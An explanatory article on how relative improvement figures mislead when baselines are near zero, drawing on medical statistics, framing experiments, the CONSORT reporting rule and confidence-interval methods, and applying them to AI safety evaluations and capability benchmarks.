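# Relative improvement figures on near-zero baselines in AI safety and capability claims

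## What do relative and absolute figures say, and what is a near-floor baseline?

A relative improvement figure gives a change as a multiple or percentage of the starting value, such as "30 times fewer", "4 times more accurate" or "down 75%". An absolute figure gives the size of the change itself. AI developers, governments and researchers use both to report how well safeguards work, how much a model helps people with dangerous tasks and how quickly models gain abilities. The two differ most when the starting value is close to zero, because a small absolute change can then be a large relative one.

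If a model fails 2% of the tests in a safety suite and its successor fails 1%, the failure rate has dropped by one percentage point in absolute terms and by half in relative terms. The success rate has risen from 98% to 99%, a relative increase of about 1%, while the odds of success have roughly doubled, from 49 successes per failure to 99. Each figure correctly describes the same change, ten fewer failures per 1,000 tests, and a press release could use any of them.

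### Definitions and formulas

A rate is the number of events divided by the number of attempts. The baseline is the rate or score that a new result is compared with. A percentage point is the unit of difference between two percentages, so a rise from 2% to 3% is one point. In the table, p₀ is the baseline rate and p₁ is the new rate. In the invented example, a model without safeguards complies with 40 of 1,000 harmful requests, and the same model with safeguards complies with 10.

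| Measure | Formula | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Rate | events ÷ attempts | 40 ÷ 1,000 = 4% before, 10 ÷ 1,000 = 1% after |
| Absolute difference | p₁ − p₀ | 1% − 4% = −3 percentage points |
| Risk ratio | p₁ ÷ p₀ | 1% ÷ 4% = 0.25 |
| Relative reduction | 1 − (p₁ ÷ p₀) | 1 − 0.25 = 75% |
| Odds | p ÷ (1 − p) | 40 ÷ 960 = 0.042 before, 10 ÷ 990 = 0.010 after |
| Odds ratio | new odds ÷ baseline odds | (10 ÷ 990) ÷ (40 ÷ 960) = 0.24 |

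"Risk" comes from medicine and means only probability, so the event may be a welcome one, such as solving a problem. When a rate goes up, the relative increase is the risk ratio minus one. A risk ratio of 3 is therefore a 200% increase. Writing "three times the baseline" as "300% more" is a mistake, because 300% more is four times the baseline.

A ratio alone doesn't show the baseline, which is the value before the change. George, Stead and Ganti (2020), in *What's the Risk*, point out that a risk ratio of 2 can describe a rise from 0.1% to 0.2% or from 45% to 90%. An absolute difference doesn't show the baseline either. Higgins, Li and Deeks (2024), in *Choosing effect measures and computing estimates of effect*, a chapter of Cochrane's handbook for reviewers of medical evidence, note that a change of two percentage points may be trivial from 58% to 60%, but from 1% to 3% it is proportionally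 far larger and may matter a good deal. A reader who has both figures can calculate the baseline by dividing the difference by one less than the ratio, and then add the difference to get the final value. For example, a rate that rose ninefold, by 4 percentage points, started at 4 ÷ 8, or 0.5%, and ended at 4.5%.

The next table holds the difference at 4 points and moves only the baseline.

| Baseline | New rate | Absolute difference | Risk ratio | Relative increase | Odds ratio |
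|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 4.5% | 4 points | 9 | 800% | 9.4 |
| 5% | 9% | 4 points | 1.8 | 80% | 1.9 |
| 20% | 24% | 4 points | 1.2 | 20% | 1.26 |
| 50% | 54% | 4 points | 1.08 | 8% | 1.17 |

Each row amounts to 40 additional events in every 1,000 attempts. The ratio shrinks from 9 to 1.08 because the same 4 points are added to a larger baseline. A rate cannot pass 100%, so the risk ratio can never exceed one divided by the baseline, as Higgins and colleagues note. The largest possible ratio is 2 on a baseline of 50%, 20 on 5%, and 200 on 0.5%. A thirtyfold increase therefore implies a baseline of 3.3% or less, even if the baseline isn't reported. A thirtyfold decrease can start from a high baseline, such as 60%, but it has to end at 3.3% or below.

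Readers tend to mistake the odds ratio for a risk ratio. It equals the risk ratio multiplied by (1 − p₀) ÷ (1 − p₁), so the two nearly agree when both rates are small. With rates of 0.1% and 1%, an example from *Key Measures in Epidemiology*, the risk ratio is 10 and the odds ratio is 10.1. *Potential Misinterpretation of Treatment Effects Due to Use of Odds Ratios* (Knol, Duijnhoven and colleagues, 2011) puts the limit of the approximation at roughly 10%. In its example above that limit, 85% of patients survive on a drug and 70% on placebo, which gives a risk ratio of 1.2 and an odds ratio of 2.4. The two measures can also differ widely when only the baseline is small. If a success rate climbs from 2% to 60%, the risk ratio is 30 and the odds ratio is 73.5. Odds ratios are common because logistic regression, a standard method for adjusting results for other variables, produces them by default.

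### Percent and percentage points

"Improved by 50%" can mean a relative change or a change in percentage points. If a model scored 2% on a test, a relative improvement of 50% takes it to 3%, while an improvement of 50 percentage points takes it to 52%. From a starting score of 40%, the results are closer together, at 60% and 90%, so the ambiguity is worst near zero. If the writer was referring to failures, the phrase can also mean that the failure rate dropped from 2% to 1%.

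*Percentages and percentage points*, a style page from the UK's Office for National Statistics, explains that a fall of 1 percentage point takes 10% to 9%, while a fall of 1% takes it to 9.9%. A UK government page confused the two, according to Full Fact's *Government website makes percentage error on National Insurance rise*. The page said that National Insurance contributions, a tax on earnings, would go up by 1.25% in April 2022, but the planned increase was 1.25 percentage points, which for many people meant a rise of more than 10%.

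The same slip has occurred with AI results. Humanity's Last Exam is a benchmark of very hard academic questions. *Technical Performance* (2026), a chapter of the yearly AI Index from Stanford's institute for human-centered AI, reports that accuracy on it rose by 30 percentage points in one year, from under 10% to 38.3%. VentureBeat's article about the index, *Frontier models are failing one in three production attempts* (2026), says the models "improved 30%". A 30% improvement on a score of about 8% would have brought them to just under 11%. The actual relative increase was around 360%, so the loose wording greatly understated the gain, although people usually worry that loose percentages exaggerate.

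Some AI papers print the formulas behind their improvement figures, so readers can tell whether a figure is relative or absolute. *Anagent For Enhancing Scientific Table & Figure Analysis* (2026) defines both an absolute difference in percentage points and a relative difference in percent. *Prompt2Skill* (2026), which tests a way of improving the instructions that a model works from, reports average gains of 36.1% and 83.0% over two alternatives. According to its appendix, these are averages of relative changes, not of gains in accuracy points, across 19 pairings of a model with a benchmark, and a pairing with a small baseline score can contribute a large relative change. For example, if one benchmark score rises from 1% to 3% and another from 60% to 63%, the relative changes are 200% and 5%, which average 102.5%, while the average gain is 2.5 percentage points.

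### When a baseline is near the floor

A near-floor baseline is one so close to zero that it rests on few observed events. As a working rule, that means a rate below about 5% or fewer than ten events. A baseline below 5% makes ratios of more than 20 possible. With fewer than ten events, a few chance outcomes can greatly change the baseline, and therefore the ratio, whatever the percentage is. The two limits meet at 200 attempts, where 5% is ten events. In a smaller test the count is the stricter limit, so nine events in 50 attempts is a near-floor baseline even though the rate is 18%. Knol and colleagues cite a medical trial in which 3 of 14 doctors made a dosing error with one style of drug label and 11 of 14 with another. The baseline was 21%, but it rested on only three doctors.

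No authority has set these numbers. *Dealing with rare events in Cochrane reviews* (Kanellopoulou) says there is no globally accepted definition of a rare event and mentions risks below 1%, or even below 0.1%, so 5% is generous by medical standards. The count of ten has a better precedent. Starting with data for 2023, the US National Center for Health Statistics prints an asterisk in place of any death rate based on fewer than 10 deaths because it considers such rates too unreliable to show, according to *Implementation of New Data Presentation Standards for Rates and Counts for Mortality* (Kochanek, Murphy and colleagues). The previous cut-off was 20, which the paper calls "convenient, if somewhat arbitrary". Ten also matches the center's threshold for protecting privacy, so the choice was not purely statistical.

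At a baseline of exactly zero, the risk ratio is undefined because it would require dividing by zero, but the absolute difference can still be calculated. Statisticians commonly work around this by adding half an event to each cell of the two-by-two table of events and non-events, which turns 0 out of 100 against 5 out of 100 into a risk ratio of 11. That ratio depends as much on the added half as on the data. AI researchers face the same problem. *Breaking Barriers* (2025), a study of whether training a model by reinforcement in one field helps it in others, had to create a special relative measure because a base model can score zero. The study presents its relative figures as a complement to the absolute ones and says they make the contrasts between fields sharper. They do, but they are not additional evidence, because both sets of figures are calculated from the same test scores.

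A capability test has a near-floor baseline when successes are rare, as on a new and very hard benchmark. A safety test has one when failures are rare, as when a well-protected model complies with one harmful request in a hundred. A score near the ceiling is also a failure rate near the floor, so a single benchmark can go from rare successes to rare failures as models improve. The relative size of a two-point gain depends on the starting score. Going from 2% to 4% doubles successes, going from 50% to 52% raises successes and lowers failures by only 4% each, and going from 96% to 98% halves failures.

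The choice of which event to count therefore matters. Swapping successes for failures only reverses the sign of the absolute difference and inverts the odds ratio, but it can change the risk ratio drastically, from 0.5 to 1.01 in the example that opened this section. Higgins and colleagues suggest, as a rule of thumb, counting the less common outcome, partly because risk ratios for rare harms have proved more consistent across studies than risk ratios for their absence. A developer who reports failures instead of successes on a safety test is therefore following sound practice, but that practice leads directly to small baselines.

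### Which comparison answers which question

A ratio also depends on the baseline the researcher chose. Suppose 12% of novices complete a risky task with the help of a new model. That is six times the success rate with only the internet (2%), twice the rate with the developer's previous model (6%), 1.2 times the rate with a rival's model (10%), and half the rate with the new model stripped of its safeguards (24%).

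Comparing a model with an earlier one shows what changed between versions. This suits a developer tracking its own progress, but the baseline changes with every release. If each new model's success rate is a quarter higher than the last one's, each step looks modest, but ten steps raise a 2% rate to almost 19%. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) describes this as a "boiling frog" dynamic, in which absolute risk mounts across the industry undetected.

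Comparing a model to the same model without its safeguards isolates the safeguards' effect. It doesn't show how much danger remains, since a 90% reduction can still leave a high rate if the unprotected model's rate was high enough.

Uplift is how much better people do at a task with AI than with the resources they would otherwise have. The usual baseline is people working with the internet but without AI. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) applies the same idea to whole scenarios, first estimating the risk in a world where nobody uses language models and then how much risk the models add. The approach fits scenarios of AI escaping human control less well, because they cannot happen without AI. Even for human tasks, it is getting harder to keep AI out of the baseline. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a standard for reporting chemical and biological evaluations, warns that search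 engines now have AI built in and that participants in the group without AI may use commercial chatbots after hours. Both would tend to raise the baseline and shrink the measured uplift.

Using a rival model as the baseline shows what releasing a new model would add to what people can already get, which is commonly called marginal risk. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) recommends this comparison for open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, because a model adds little if it only repeats capabilities that are already cheap and available. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) accepts that the comparison can be useful but objects to relying on it alone. If the rival is a closed model, its company can withdraw it within hours, but nobody can recall downloaded weights, so the release may outlast the rival that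 made it look harmless. Total risk can also grow very fast through small increments if every developer measures against everyone else's latest model.

*Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* observes that developers do not share a baseline. Two companies' ratios may therefore not be comparable even when both are correct. Researchers also use the word "uplift" differently. Some use it for any gain in human performance from AI, while safety researchers mostly use it for gains that could create or amplify risk. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) proposes that researchers drop the label "human uplift study" and instead state the AI system, the human outcome, the population, and the alternative with which they compared the system.

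## What has medicine learned about relative and absolute figures?

*Risk ratio, odds ratio, risk difference* (Colnet, Josse and colleagues, 2023) traces medicine's argument over relative and absolute figures back to 1958, when Sheps asked in the New England Journal of Medicine whether researchers should count failures or successes, and whether to compare them in relative or absolute terms. Much of the argument concerns small baselines, because in many trials most patients never have the stroke or blood clot that a drug might prevent or cause.

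### The 1995 pill warning

On 18 October 1995 the UK's Committee on Safety of Medicines sent all British doctors and pharmacists a warning about contraceptive pills containing desogestrel or gestodene, the hormones in the newer "third-generation" brands. *Advising women on which pill to take*, a BMJ editorial (Guillebaud, 1995), noted that the committee had relied on three then unpublished studies. The government's Chief Medical Officer, who took part in the decision, defended it in The Independent's *Anatomy of a Pill scare*. He wrote that the studies associated the newer pills with "twice the risk of venous thrombosis" (blood clots in the veins) compared with other pills.

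Doubling a very small risk still leaves a small risk. NZ Skeptics' *A Bitter Pill?* (2000) reports that early studies put the absolute risk for women on the pill at three to six clots per 10,000 women per year. Doubling a baseline of three would add three cases a year per 10,000 women, raising the risk from 0.03% to 0.06%. These figures are only a rough guide to 1995, because the early pills contained more oestrogen, which raises the risk of clots. The true baseline in 1995 was probably lower, and the number of additional cases smaller.

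Thousands of women gave up the pill, although the official advice was to finish the course and see a doctor. The Independent later covered a report that estimated this led to 30,000 more conceptions and 10,000 more abortions than expected. Pregnancy also causes clots. The Independent's *Health* gives the risk during pregnancy as twice the risk on a third-generation pill, or about four times the risk on the older pills. A woman who stopped because of the warning and then became pregnant therefore increased her risk of a clot.

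Prescription data suggest a milder reaction. *The impact of the October 1995 'pill scare' on oral contraceptive use* (1997) found that the number of women prescribed the pill barely changed, and that most of the change in prescriptions came from women switching to older brands. Women on the pill at the time were as likely to have no pill prescription six months later as women on it a year earlier. Both accounts could be right, because a prescription doesn't show whether a woman kept taking her pills, and switching brands incorrectly can lead to pregnancy. But the estimate of 30,000 conceptions also depends on how many were expected without a warning.

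It's also unclear how much of the reaction came from the word "twice". *The Social Amplification of Risk and the Hazard Sequence* (Barnett and Breakwell, 2003) argues that earlier warnings about a hazard can affect how the public responds to later ones, and researchers had been linking the pill to clots since the 1960s. No comparison group of doctors received a version with absolute figures, so the episode cannot separate the effect of the format from the effect of the news.

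### Experiments on framing

Experiments can make that separation by giving different people the same result in different formats. In *Presenting the improved possibility for staying well might be better than talking*, researchers asked general practitioners to imagine being a 55-year-old woman offered a medicine. When told it would halve her risk of cardiovascular death over ten years, 68% (90 of 132) said yes. In another group, told it would raise her chance of avoiding such a death from 98% to 99%, only 18% (25 of 136) did. Both descriptions refer to the same drop in risk, from 2% to 1%. In a second scenario, with a man at higher risk, the shares were 86% and 16%.

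The relative format alone probably doesn't explain gaps this large. The second wording also described survival instead of death, and in the first scenario it gave the baseline, which the first wording omitted. A doctor who declines an increase in survival from 98% to 99% may be deciding sensibly, using information the other doctors lacked.

Fahey and colleagues ran a similar test in 1995 on members of health authorities, who decide health policy. They described the results of mammography and one other programme in four ways: as a relative reduction, an absolute reduction, the share of patients without the event, and the number needed to treat. The last is how many people must have the treatment for one of them to benefit, and it equals one divided by the absolute difference. Members were significantly more willing to fund a programme when its results were given as a relative reduction. The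 effect was greater for mammography, where the outcome is rarer and so the relative and absolute figures differ more.

In a larger trial, *The Effect of Alternative Summary Statistics for Communicating Risk Reduction on Decisions* (2009), Carling, Kristoffersen and colleagues asked 2,978 people online to imagine having high cholesterol and decide whether to take a statin, a cholesterol-lowering drug, every day for $50 a month. The figures assumed that the drug would cut the ten-year risk of heart disease from 6% to 4.2%, a 30% relative reduction. Each participant saw this reduction in one of six formats. Among those who saw the relative reduction, 74% chose the drug, compared with 51% to 56% in the five groups that saw absolute formats.

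Carling and colleagues had first asked participants how much they minded heart disease, the cost and the daily pill. In every group, people who cared more about avoiding heart disease were more likely to choose the drug, but presenting the relative figure made people more likely to choose it whatever their values. After adjusting for those values, the researchers report an odds ratio of 2.4 for this effect. The risk ratio is only about 1.4, so a reader who mistakes the odds ratio for a risk ratio will overestimate the effect of framing.

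*Using different statistical formats for presenting health information*, a 2011 Cochrane review by Akl and colleagues, pooled this kind of evidence from 35 studies with 83 comparisons. Because the studies used different scales, the review expressed each difference in standard deviations, the usual measure of how widely answers vary between people. By convention, a difference of 0.2 is small, 0.5 is medium and 0.8 is large. In the table, a positive number means the first format scored higher, and the brackets contain 95% confidence intervals.

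| Formats compared | Understanding | Perceived size of effect | Persuasiveness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relative vs absolute reduction | 0.02 (−0.39 to 0.43) | 0.41 (0.03 to 0.79) | 0.66 (0.51 to 0.81) |
| Relative reduction vs number needed to treat | 0.73 (0.43 to 1.04) | 1.15 (0.80 to 1.50) | 0.65 (0.51 to 0.80) |
| Absolute reduction vs number needed to treat | 0.42 (0.12 to 0.71) | 0.79 (0.43 to 1.15) | 0.05 (−0.04 to 0.15) |

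If answers follow a bell curve, a difference of 0.66 means that the typical person who sees the relative figure is more persuaded than about three-quarters of those who see the absolute one. The reviewers found no differences between health professionals and consumers, so training doesn't seem to reduce the effect.

The result for understanding is less clear, because the pooled difference between relative and absolute reductions is close to zero but the interval is wide enough to include a moderate effect in either direction. *Presenting quantitative information about decision outcomes*, a later primer for designers of patient decision aids, concludes that relative formats do reduce understanding, and that they make reductions look larger, particularly when baseline risks are small. Some doctors favour the number needed to treat as a plain alternative, but it did worst on understanding in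 Cochrane's comparisons, and the primer also reports that patients understand it poorly.

All of this evidence concerns what people think or say they would do. Cochrane's reviewers found no comparison that measured behaviour and rated the overall quality of the evidence as moderate, partly for that reason. They also counted no studies of policymakers, though Fahey's health authority members come close. Carling's participants made a hypothetical choice, and for 68% of them the scenario had little or no connection with their own experience. The effect on stated decisions is well supported. It's reasonable to expect some effect on real decisions too, but its size is unknown because real patients can ask questions and have more at stake. The experiments also don't settle which format leads to better decisions. If 74% of people choose a drug after reading one sentence and 51% after reading another,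 at least one of the sentences is leading some of them to the wrong choice, but we can't tell which from the percentages.

### The CONSORT rule

Medical journals dealt with the problem by asking for both figures. CONSORT, first published in 1996 and endorsed by many journals, is a checklist of what a report of a randomised trial should contain. Its wording has become firmer, as the comparison of versions in *CONSORT 2025 statement* (2025) shows. For yes-or-no outcomes, item 17b of the 2010 checklist read "presentation of both absolute and relative effect sizes is recommended". The 2025 version drops "is recommended" and moves this to item 26, which lists what to report for every primary and secondary outcome. Item 26 also includes the number of participants in the analysis, the result in each group, and the effect size with its precision, such as a 95% confidence interval.

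In the explanation that accompanies the 2025 checklist, Hopewell, Chan and colleagues argue that neither figure gives a complete picture. They cite the framing research but also see dangers in using absolute figures alone, because a risk difference depends on the baseline and so applies less well to other populations. They add that even a risk ratio close to one can matter for public health when the outcome is common. A large ratio on a rare outcome may not matter much for public health, but it can matter to a person already at high risk.

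The rule is somewhat looser for abstracts, which are all that many readers see. Under the expanded checklist, an abstract should give the result for each group and one effect size for the main outcome. Readers can still calculate any of the measures from the two groups' results.

There is little direct evidence on how many trials give both effect sizes, and Hopewell and colleagues cite no survey of this in explaining item 26. The closest figures they cite come from 196 trials of invasive pain treatments in six major journals, of which 85% reported the absolute risk of harms in each group and 76% gave the denominators. Knol and colleagues examined 193 trials from 2008 that had a yes-or-no main outcome. Only 24 gave an odds ratio for it, but in five trials the odds ratio differed from the risk ratio by more than 100%. These surveys cover leading journals, so practice elsewhere may be worse.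 CONSORT also has no enforcement powers, so it depends on editors and reviewers to insist on it.

### Are relative effects more stable?

The best argument for relative figures is that they often vary less between groups of patients. Colnet and colleagues illustrate this with drugs that lower blood pressure to prevent strokes.

| Patients | Stroke risk over five years, untreated | Treated | Risk ratio | Absolute difference | Number needed to treat |
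|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moderate risk | 20% | 12% | 0.6 | −8 points | 13 |
| Mild risk | 1.5% | 0.9% | 0.6 | −0.6 points | 167 |
| Both groups together | | | 0.6 | −4.5 points | 22 |

Suppose a patient's untreated risk of stroke is 5%. Multiplying by the risk ratio gives a treated risk of 3%, a benefit of 2 percentage points, so a doctor would have to treat 50 such patients to prevent one stroke. Subtracting the overall difference of 4.5 points would instead give a treated risk of 0.5%, which is far too optimistic. For a patient in the mild group, the same subtraction gives a risk of minus 3%. Doctors should therefore apply the relative figure to a new patient's untreated risk and use the resulting absolute figure to make the decision.

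This only works if the ratio really is the same at other baselines, and statisticians disagree about which ratio, if any, has that property. Doi, Furuya-Kanamori and colleagues (2020), in *Questionable utility of the relative risk in clinical research*, want trials to stop using risk ratios and report odds ratios instead. One of their objections is the ceiling on the risk ratio, which falls as the baseline rises. The earlier example of a rate that goes from 0.5% to 4.5% has a risk ratio of 9. Applied to a baseline of 20%, that ratio gives a rate of 180%, which is impossible. An odds ratio always gives a possible answer, through the formula

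p₁ = (OR × p₀) ÷ (1 + p₀ × (OR − 1)),

where OR is the odds ratio, p₀ the new baseline and p₁ the predicted rate. The odds ratio in the example is 9.4, which turns a baseline of 20% into 70%. That is a possible rate, but it is right only if the odds ratio stays constant. The ceiling is also a problem only for increases. A risk ratio below one, such as the 0.6 for strokes, gives a possible answer at any baseline.

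Doi and colleagues also give a hypothetical example in which 77% of people with lung cancer smoke at least ten cigarettes a day, compared with 58% of people without it. When they vary how common the cancer is, the odds ratio stays at 2.4, but the risk ratio falls from about 2.2 when 10% of people have the disease to about 1.1 when 90% do. They found the same pattern in data from 140,620 trials in Cochrane reviews, with no association between odds ratios and how common the outcome was.

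The choice can affect treatment. In one set of prostate cancer trials that Doi and colleagues discuss, the pooled odds ratio was 0.64 and the pooled risk ratio 0.75. For men with a 5% risk of dying from the cancer, the odds ratio implies that doctors must treat 58 to prevent one death, and the risk ratio implies 80. (The paper attaches these two numbers to a baseline of 10%, but at 10% the formulas give about 30 and 40.)

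Xiao, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *Is OR "portable" in meta-analysis?*, objected that pooling trials of unrelated treatments can hide a pattern that exists within each treatment. They examined 40,243 meta-analyses, each of which combines several studies of one question, and calculated the correlation between the odds ratio and the baseline risk within each. In nearly half, the correlation was stronger than 0.5 in either direction, and it was usually negative, with higher odds ratios in studies with lower baselines. Some of this must be chance, because a meta-analysis needed only three studies to qualify, and a control group that happens to have many events both raises the baseline and lowers the odds ratio. Doi and colleagues defended their position in *The Odds Ratio is 'portable' across baseline risk but not the Relative Risk* (2022), blaming the correlations on collider bias, a distortion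 that can come from how studies are selected.

That response was not published until 2022, but Xiao, Chu and colleagues (2021) had already answered the defence in *Odds Ratios are far from "portable"*. They rejected the explanation by collider bias and called the original argument circular, because the lung cancer illustration fixed the shares of smokers among people with and without the disease, and these shares determine the odds ratio. In the stroke example, the risk ratio is constant while the odds ratio falls from 0.60 in the mild group to 0.55 in the moderate one. After examining 20,198 meta-analyses, Xiao and colleagues concluded that neither ratio is stable everywhere and recommended reporting how an effect changes with the baseline.

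The second reply did not end the dispute, and *Hidden in Plain Sight* (2026) still repeats Doi's argument about the ceiling. But the odds ratio doesn't average sensibly across groups. Suppose a treatment raises the success rate from 20% to 40% in one half of the patients and from 60% to 80% in the other. The odds ratio is 2.67 in each half but 2.25 overall, even if the study has no flaws. The absolute difference is 20 points in each half and overall.

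The critics have the stronger case on the main question. A ratio can mathematically stay constant without doing so in practice, and which measure stays constant depends on how the treatment works. Colnet and colleagues illustrate this with Russian roulette. One pull of the trigger kills a sixth of the people who would otherwise have survived, so the survival rate is always five-sixths of what it would have been. If 1% of a group would have died anyway, deaths rise to 17.5%, a risk ratio of 17.5. If 50% would have died anyway, deaths rise to 58.3%, a risk ratio of less than 1.2, even though the gun is equally dangerous. The ratio of survival rates is stable for harmful effects of this kind, while the ordinary risk ratio is stable for a treatment that prevents a fixed share of bad outcomes.

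Most of this dispute disappears when both rates are near zero, because the two ratios are then almost equal. But neither ratio replaces the absolute figure. In an example from Xiao and colleagues, a risk rises from one in a million to ten in a million, and both ratios are about 10.

### What carries over to AI testing

The arithmetic applies fully to AI, and an AI developer could easily follow item 26, since any test that compares two models already produces a count and a denominator for each. The framing results probably apply too, although extending them to people who read system cards is an extrapolation, because the participants were judging medical treatments. Still, an official who decides whether a safeguard is good enough has a task much like that of Fahey's health authority members.

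The comparison with medicine fails because an AI test set often doesn't represent any population of uses. Under the CONSORT guidelines, researchers should report who was eligible for a trial, where it took place, and the participants' characteristics. Trial volunteers are rarely a perfect sample of future patients, but a doctor can check whether a patient resembles them and then estimate that patient's own baseline risk. If an AI model complies with 4% of the harmful requests in a test, that rate applies only to those requests, which the testers may have written or selected because they were difficult. An absolute reduction of 3 percentage points means 30 fewer failures per 1,000 test prompts, but nobody can convert that into failures per 1,000 real conversations without knowing what people ask.

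A relative reduction also depends on the mix of prompts, so the case for using it is weaker here than it was for strokes. Suppose a filter stops 90% of the otherwise successful attacks of a familiar type and 20% of those of a new type. If nine in ten of the otherwise successful attacks in the test are familiar, the relative reduction is 83%. If only one in ten are familiar once the model is in use, the same filter gives a relative reduction of 27%. Unlike strokes, which don't adapt to a drug, attackers also have a reason to switch to whatever the filter misses.

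A filter that blocks a fixed share of harmful replies has a constant risk ratio, but AI help that gives people a new way to succeed may act more like the gun in the roulette example. If in each of two groups a model enables 4% of the people who would otherwise fail at a task to succeed, a 0.5% success rate in the first group rises to about 4.5%, a ratio of 9. A 20% success rate in the second, more skilled group rises to 23.2%, a ratio of 1.16. A researcher who tested only the first group and expected a ninefold gain in the second would be badly wrong.

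## How uncertain is a ratio when the baseline rests on a few events?

Suppose an AI model solves 1 of 200 hard tasks, and its successor solves 6 of another 200 of the same kind. The success rate has risen from 0.5% to 3%, a ratio of 6. One more success by the older model would have halved the ratio to 3, whereas one more by the newer model would have raised it only to 7.

That extra baseline success could easily be due to chance. Assume that the older model's true success rate, the share of tasks it would solve in an endless test, is exactly 0.5%. In repeated tests of 200 independent tasks, it would solve none about 37% of the time, one 37% of the time, two 18% of the time, and three or more 8% of the time. If the newer model still solved six, the ratio would be undefined, 6, 3, or at most 2, respectively. The developer could have published any of these results with the same two models.

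### The interval for a ratio

A 95% confidence interval is a range from a procedure that, over repeated studies, captures the true value 95% of the time. For a risk ratio, statisticians usually calculate it on a logarithmic scale, because a ratio cannot fall below zero but can climb very high. They start from the standard error, the typical size of the chance error in an estimate. Möller and Ahrenfeldt (2021), in *Estimating Relative Risk When Observing Zero Events*, give it as

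standard error of ln(risk ratio) = √(1/a − 1/n₁ + 1/b − 1/n₀),

where a is the number of events in n₁ attempts with the new model and b is the number in n₀ baseline attempts. For the example, this is

√(1/6 − 1/200 + 1/1 − 1/200) = √1.157 = 1.075.

The interval extends 1.96 standard errors, or 2.11, to either side of ln 6, which is 1.79, so it runs from −0.32 to 3.90 on the logarithmic scale. Converted back, that is a ratio between 0.73 and 49. The results are compatible with the newer model being somewhat worse than the old one or up to 49 times as good.

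Most of this uncertainty comes from the baseline. A count of k rare events varies by chance by roughly √k, so its relative error is about 1/√k, and squaring that gives the 1/k terms in the formula. The single baseline success contributes 1 to the total of 1.157, while the six new successes contribute 0.17. For a given count of rare events, the number of attempts hardly matters. More testing therefore helps most on the baseline, as the third and fourth rows of this table show.

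| Baseline | New result | Ratio | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 of 200 | 6 of 200 | 6 | 0.73 to 49 |
| 2 of 200 | 6 of 200 | 3 | 0.61 to 15 |
| 1 of 200 | 60 of 2,000 | 6 | 0.84 to 43 |
| 10 of 2,000 | 6 of 200 | 6 | 2.2 to 16 |
| 10 of 2,000 | 60 of 2,000 | 6 | 3.1 to 12 |

The absolute difference behaves differently. It is 2.5 percentage points, and its simplest 95% interval is

2.5 ± 1.96 × √(3 × 97/200 + 0.5 × 99.5/200) = 2.5 ± 2.6,

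or about −0.1 to 5.1 points. Here the newer model's rate supplies 85% of the variance (the square of the standard error), because a rate of 3% varies more in absolute terms than a rate of 0.5%. Both intervals include no change, so neither settles whether the newer model is better. But the absolute one at least puts a useful limit on the improvement, at around 5 points, whereas "up to 49 times" rules out very little.

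### Why the usual approximation fails near zero

Both calculations rely on the central limit theorem, which implies that the average of many independent results approximately follows a bell curve. This approximation is poor near zero, where the possible results are few and lopsided. The standard formula for a single rate, often called the Wald interval, is p ± 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n). For 1 success in 200, it runs from −0.5% to 1.5%, even though a success rate cannot be negative. For 0 in 200, its width is zero, which would mean that the model can never succeed. If the true rate is 0.5%, 37% of tests with 200 attempts produce that zero-width interval, so the nominal 95% interval contains the true rate only about 63% of the time.

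The logarithmic interval for the ratio has the same weakness. Möller and Ahrenfeldt note that the approximation generally requires at least 5 or 10 events in each cell of the table, so the range of 0.73 to 49 is rough. In *Recommended confidence intervals for two independent binomial proportions*, Fagerland, Lydersen and Laake (2011) also found that the logarithmic interval performs poorly unless samples are large. For the absolute difference, they calculated that the simple interval captures the true value 92% to 94% of the time in most cases with small groups, and less often when rates are below 5%.

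Several methods avoid the problem, and they differ in how they decide which true rates are plausible.

| Method for a single rate | 0 of 200 | 1 of 200 | 6 of 200 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wald | 0% to 0% | −0.5% to 1.5% | 0.6% to 5.4% |
| Wilson | 0% to 1.9% | 0.09% to 2.8% | 1.4% to 6.4% |
| Clopper-Pearson | 0% to 1.8% | 0.01% to 2.8% | 1.1% to 6.4% |
| Bayesian, uniform prior | 0.01% to 1.8% | 0.12% to 2.7% | 1.4% to 6.4% |

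Wilson's method still uses a bell curve, but it calculates the standard error from each candidate rate instead of from the observed one. A candidate stays in the interval if the observed rate lies within 1.96 of those standard errors. Solving for the two ends gives

[p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)] ÷ (1 + z²/n), with z = 1.96.

The Clopper-Pearson method uses the exact probability of each possible count instead of a bell-curve approximation. It excludes a candidate rate if that rate gives less than a 2.5% chance of a count at least as high as the one observed, or less than a 2.5% chance of one at least as low. The resulting interval is guaranteed to contain the true rate at least 95% of the time, whatever that rate is, but it is usually wider than necessary.

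A Bayesian interval starts with a prior, a distribution of the rates considered plausible before the test, and updates it with the results. With a uniform prior, which treats all rates from 0% to 100% as equally likely, s successes and f failures give a Beta(1 + s, 1 + f) distribution, and the interval covers its middle 95%. Unlike a confidence interval, it has a 95% probability of containing the true rate, if one accepts the prior. The prior matters when the observed rate is near zero. After 1 success in 200, for example, the mean of the updated distribution is 2/202, or about 1%, twice the observed rate.

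Koopman's score interval extends Wilson's idea to ratios. For each candidate ratio, it finds the pair of rates with that ratio that best fits both results, and uses those rates to calculate how much chance variation to expect. It keeps the candidate if the observed results fall within 1.96 standard errors of the values expected under that ratio. In the example, this gives about 0.96 to 38, and a Bayesian interval with uniform priors gives about 0.9 to 30. Both are narrower than 0.73 to 49 but still wide, since no method can make up for having only one baseline success. *Compbdt* cites a comparison of 73 intervals for a ratio, in which an approximate score method with half an event added to each count did best.

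Statisticians disagree about whether an interval should reach 95% coverage at every possible true rate or only on average. *Confidence intervals for Proportions* notes that many researchers consider the stricter standard excessive. It also rejects the common advice to switch to an "exact" method when counts are small, because good score methods now work across the whole range. The statistics program SAS still includes Wald intervals in its default output. The Python library statsmodels offers score intervals as an alternative.

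In *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, Miller (2024) recommended standard errors from the central limit theorem for evaluations with a large number of questions. In *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025) replied that many important tests now have only tens or hundreds of questions. They drew 100 true success rates at random from 0% to 100% and simulated 200 tests at each rate for each of four test sizes, from 3 to 100 questions. At 100 questions, 95% intervals based on the theorem contained the true rate 92.5% of the time. The bootstrap, which estimates uncertainty by repeatedly resampling the observed results, also fell short of 95%, while Wilson and Bayesian intervals came close to it.

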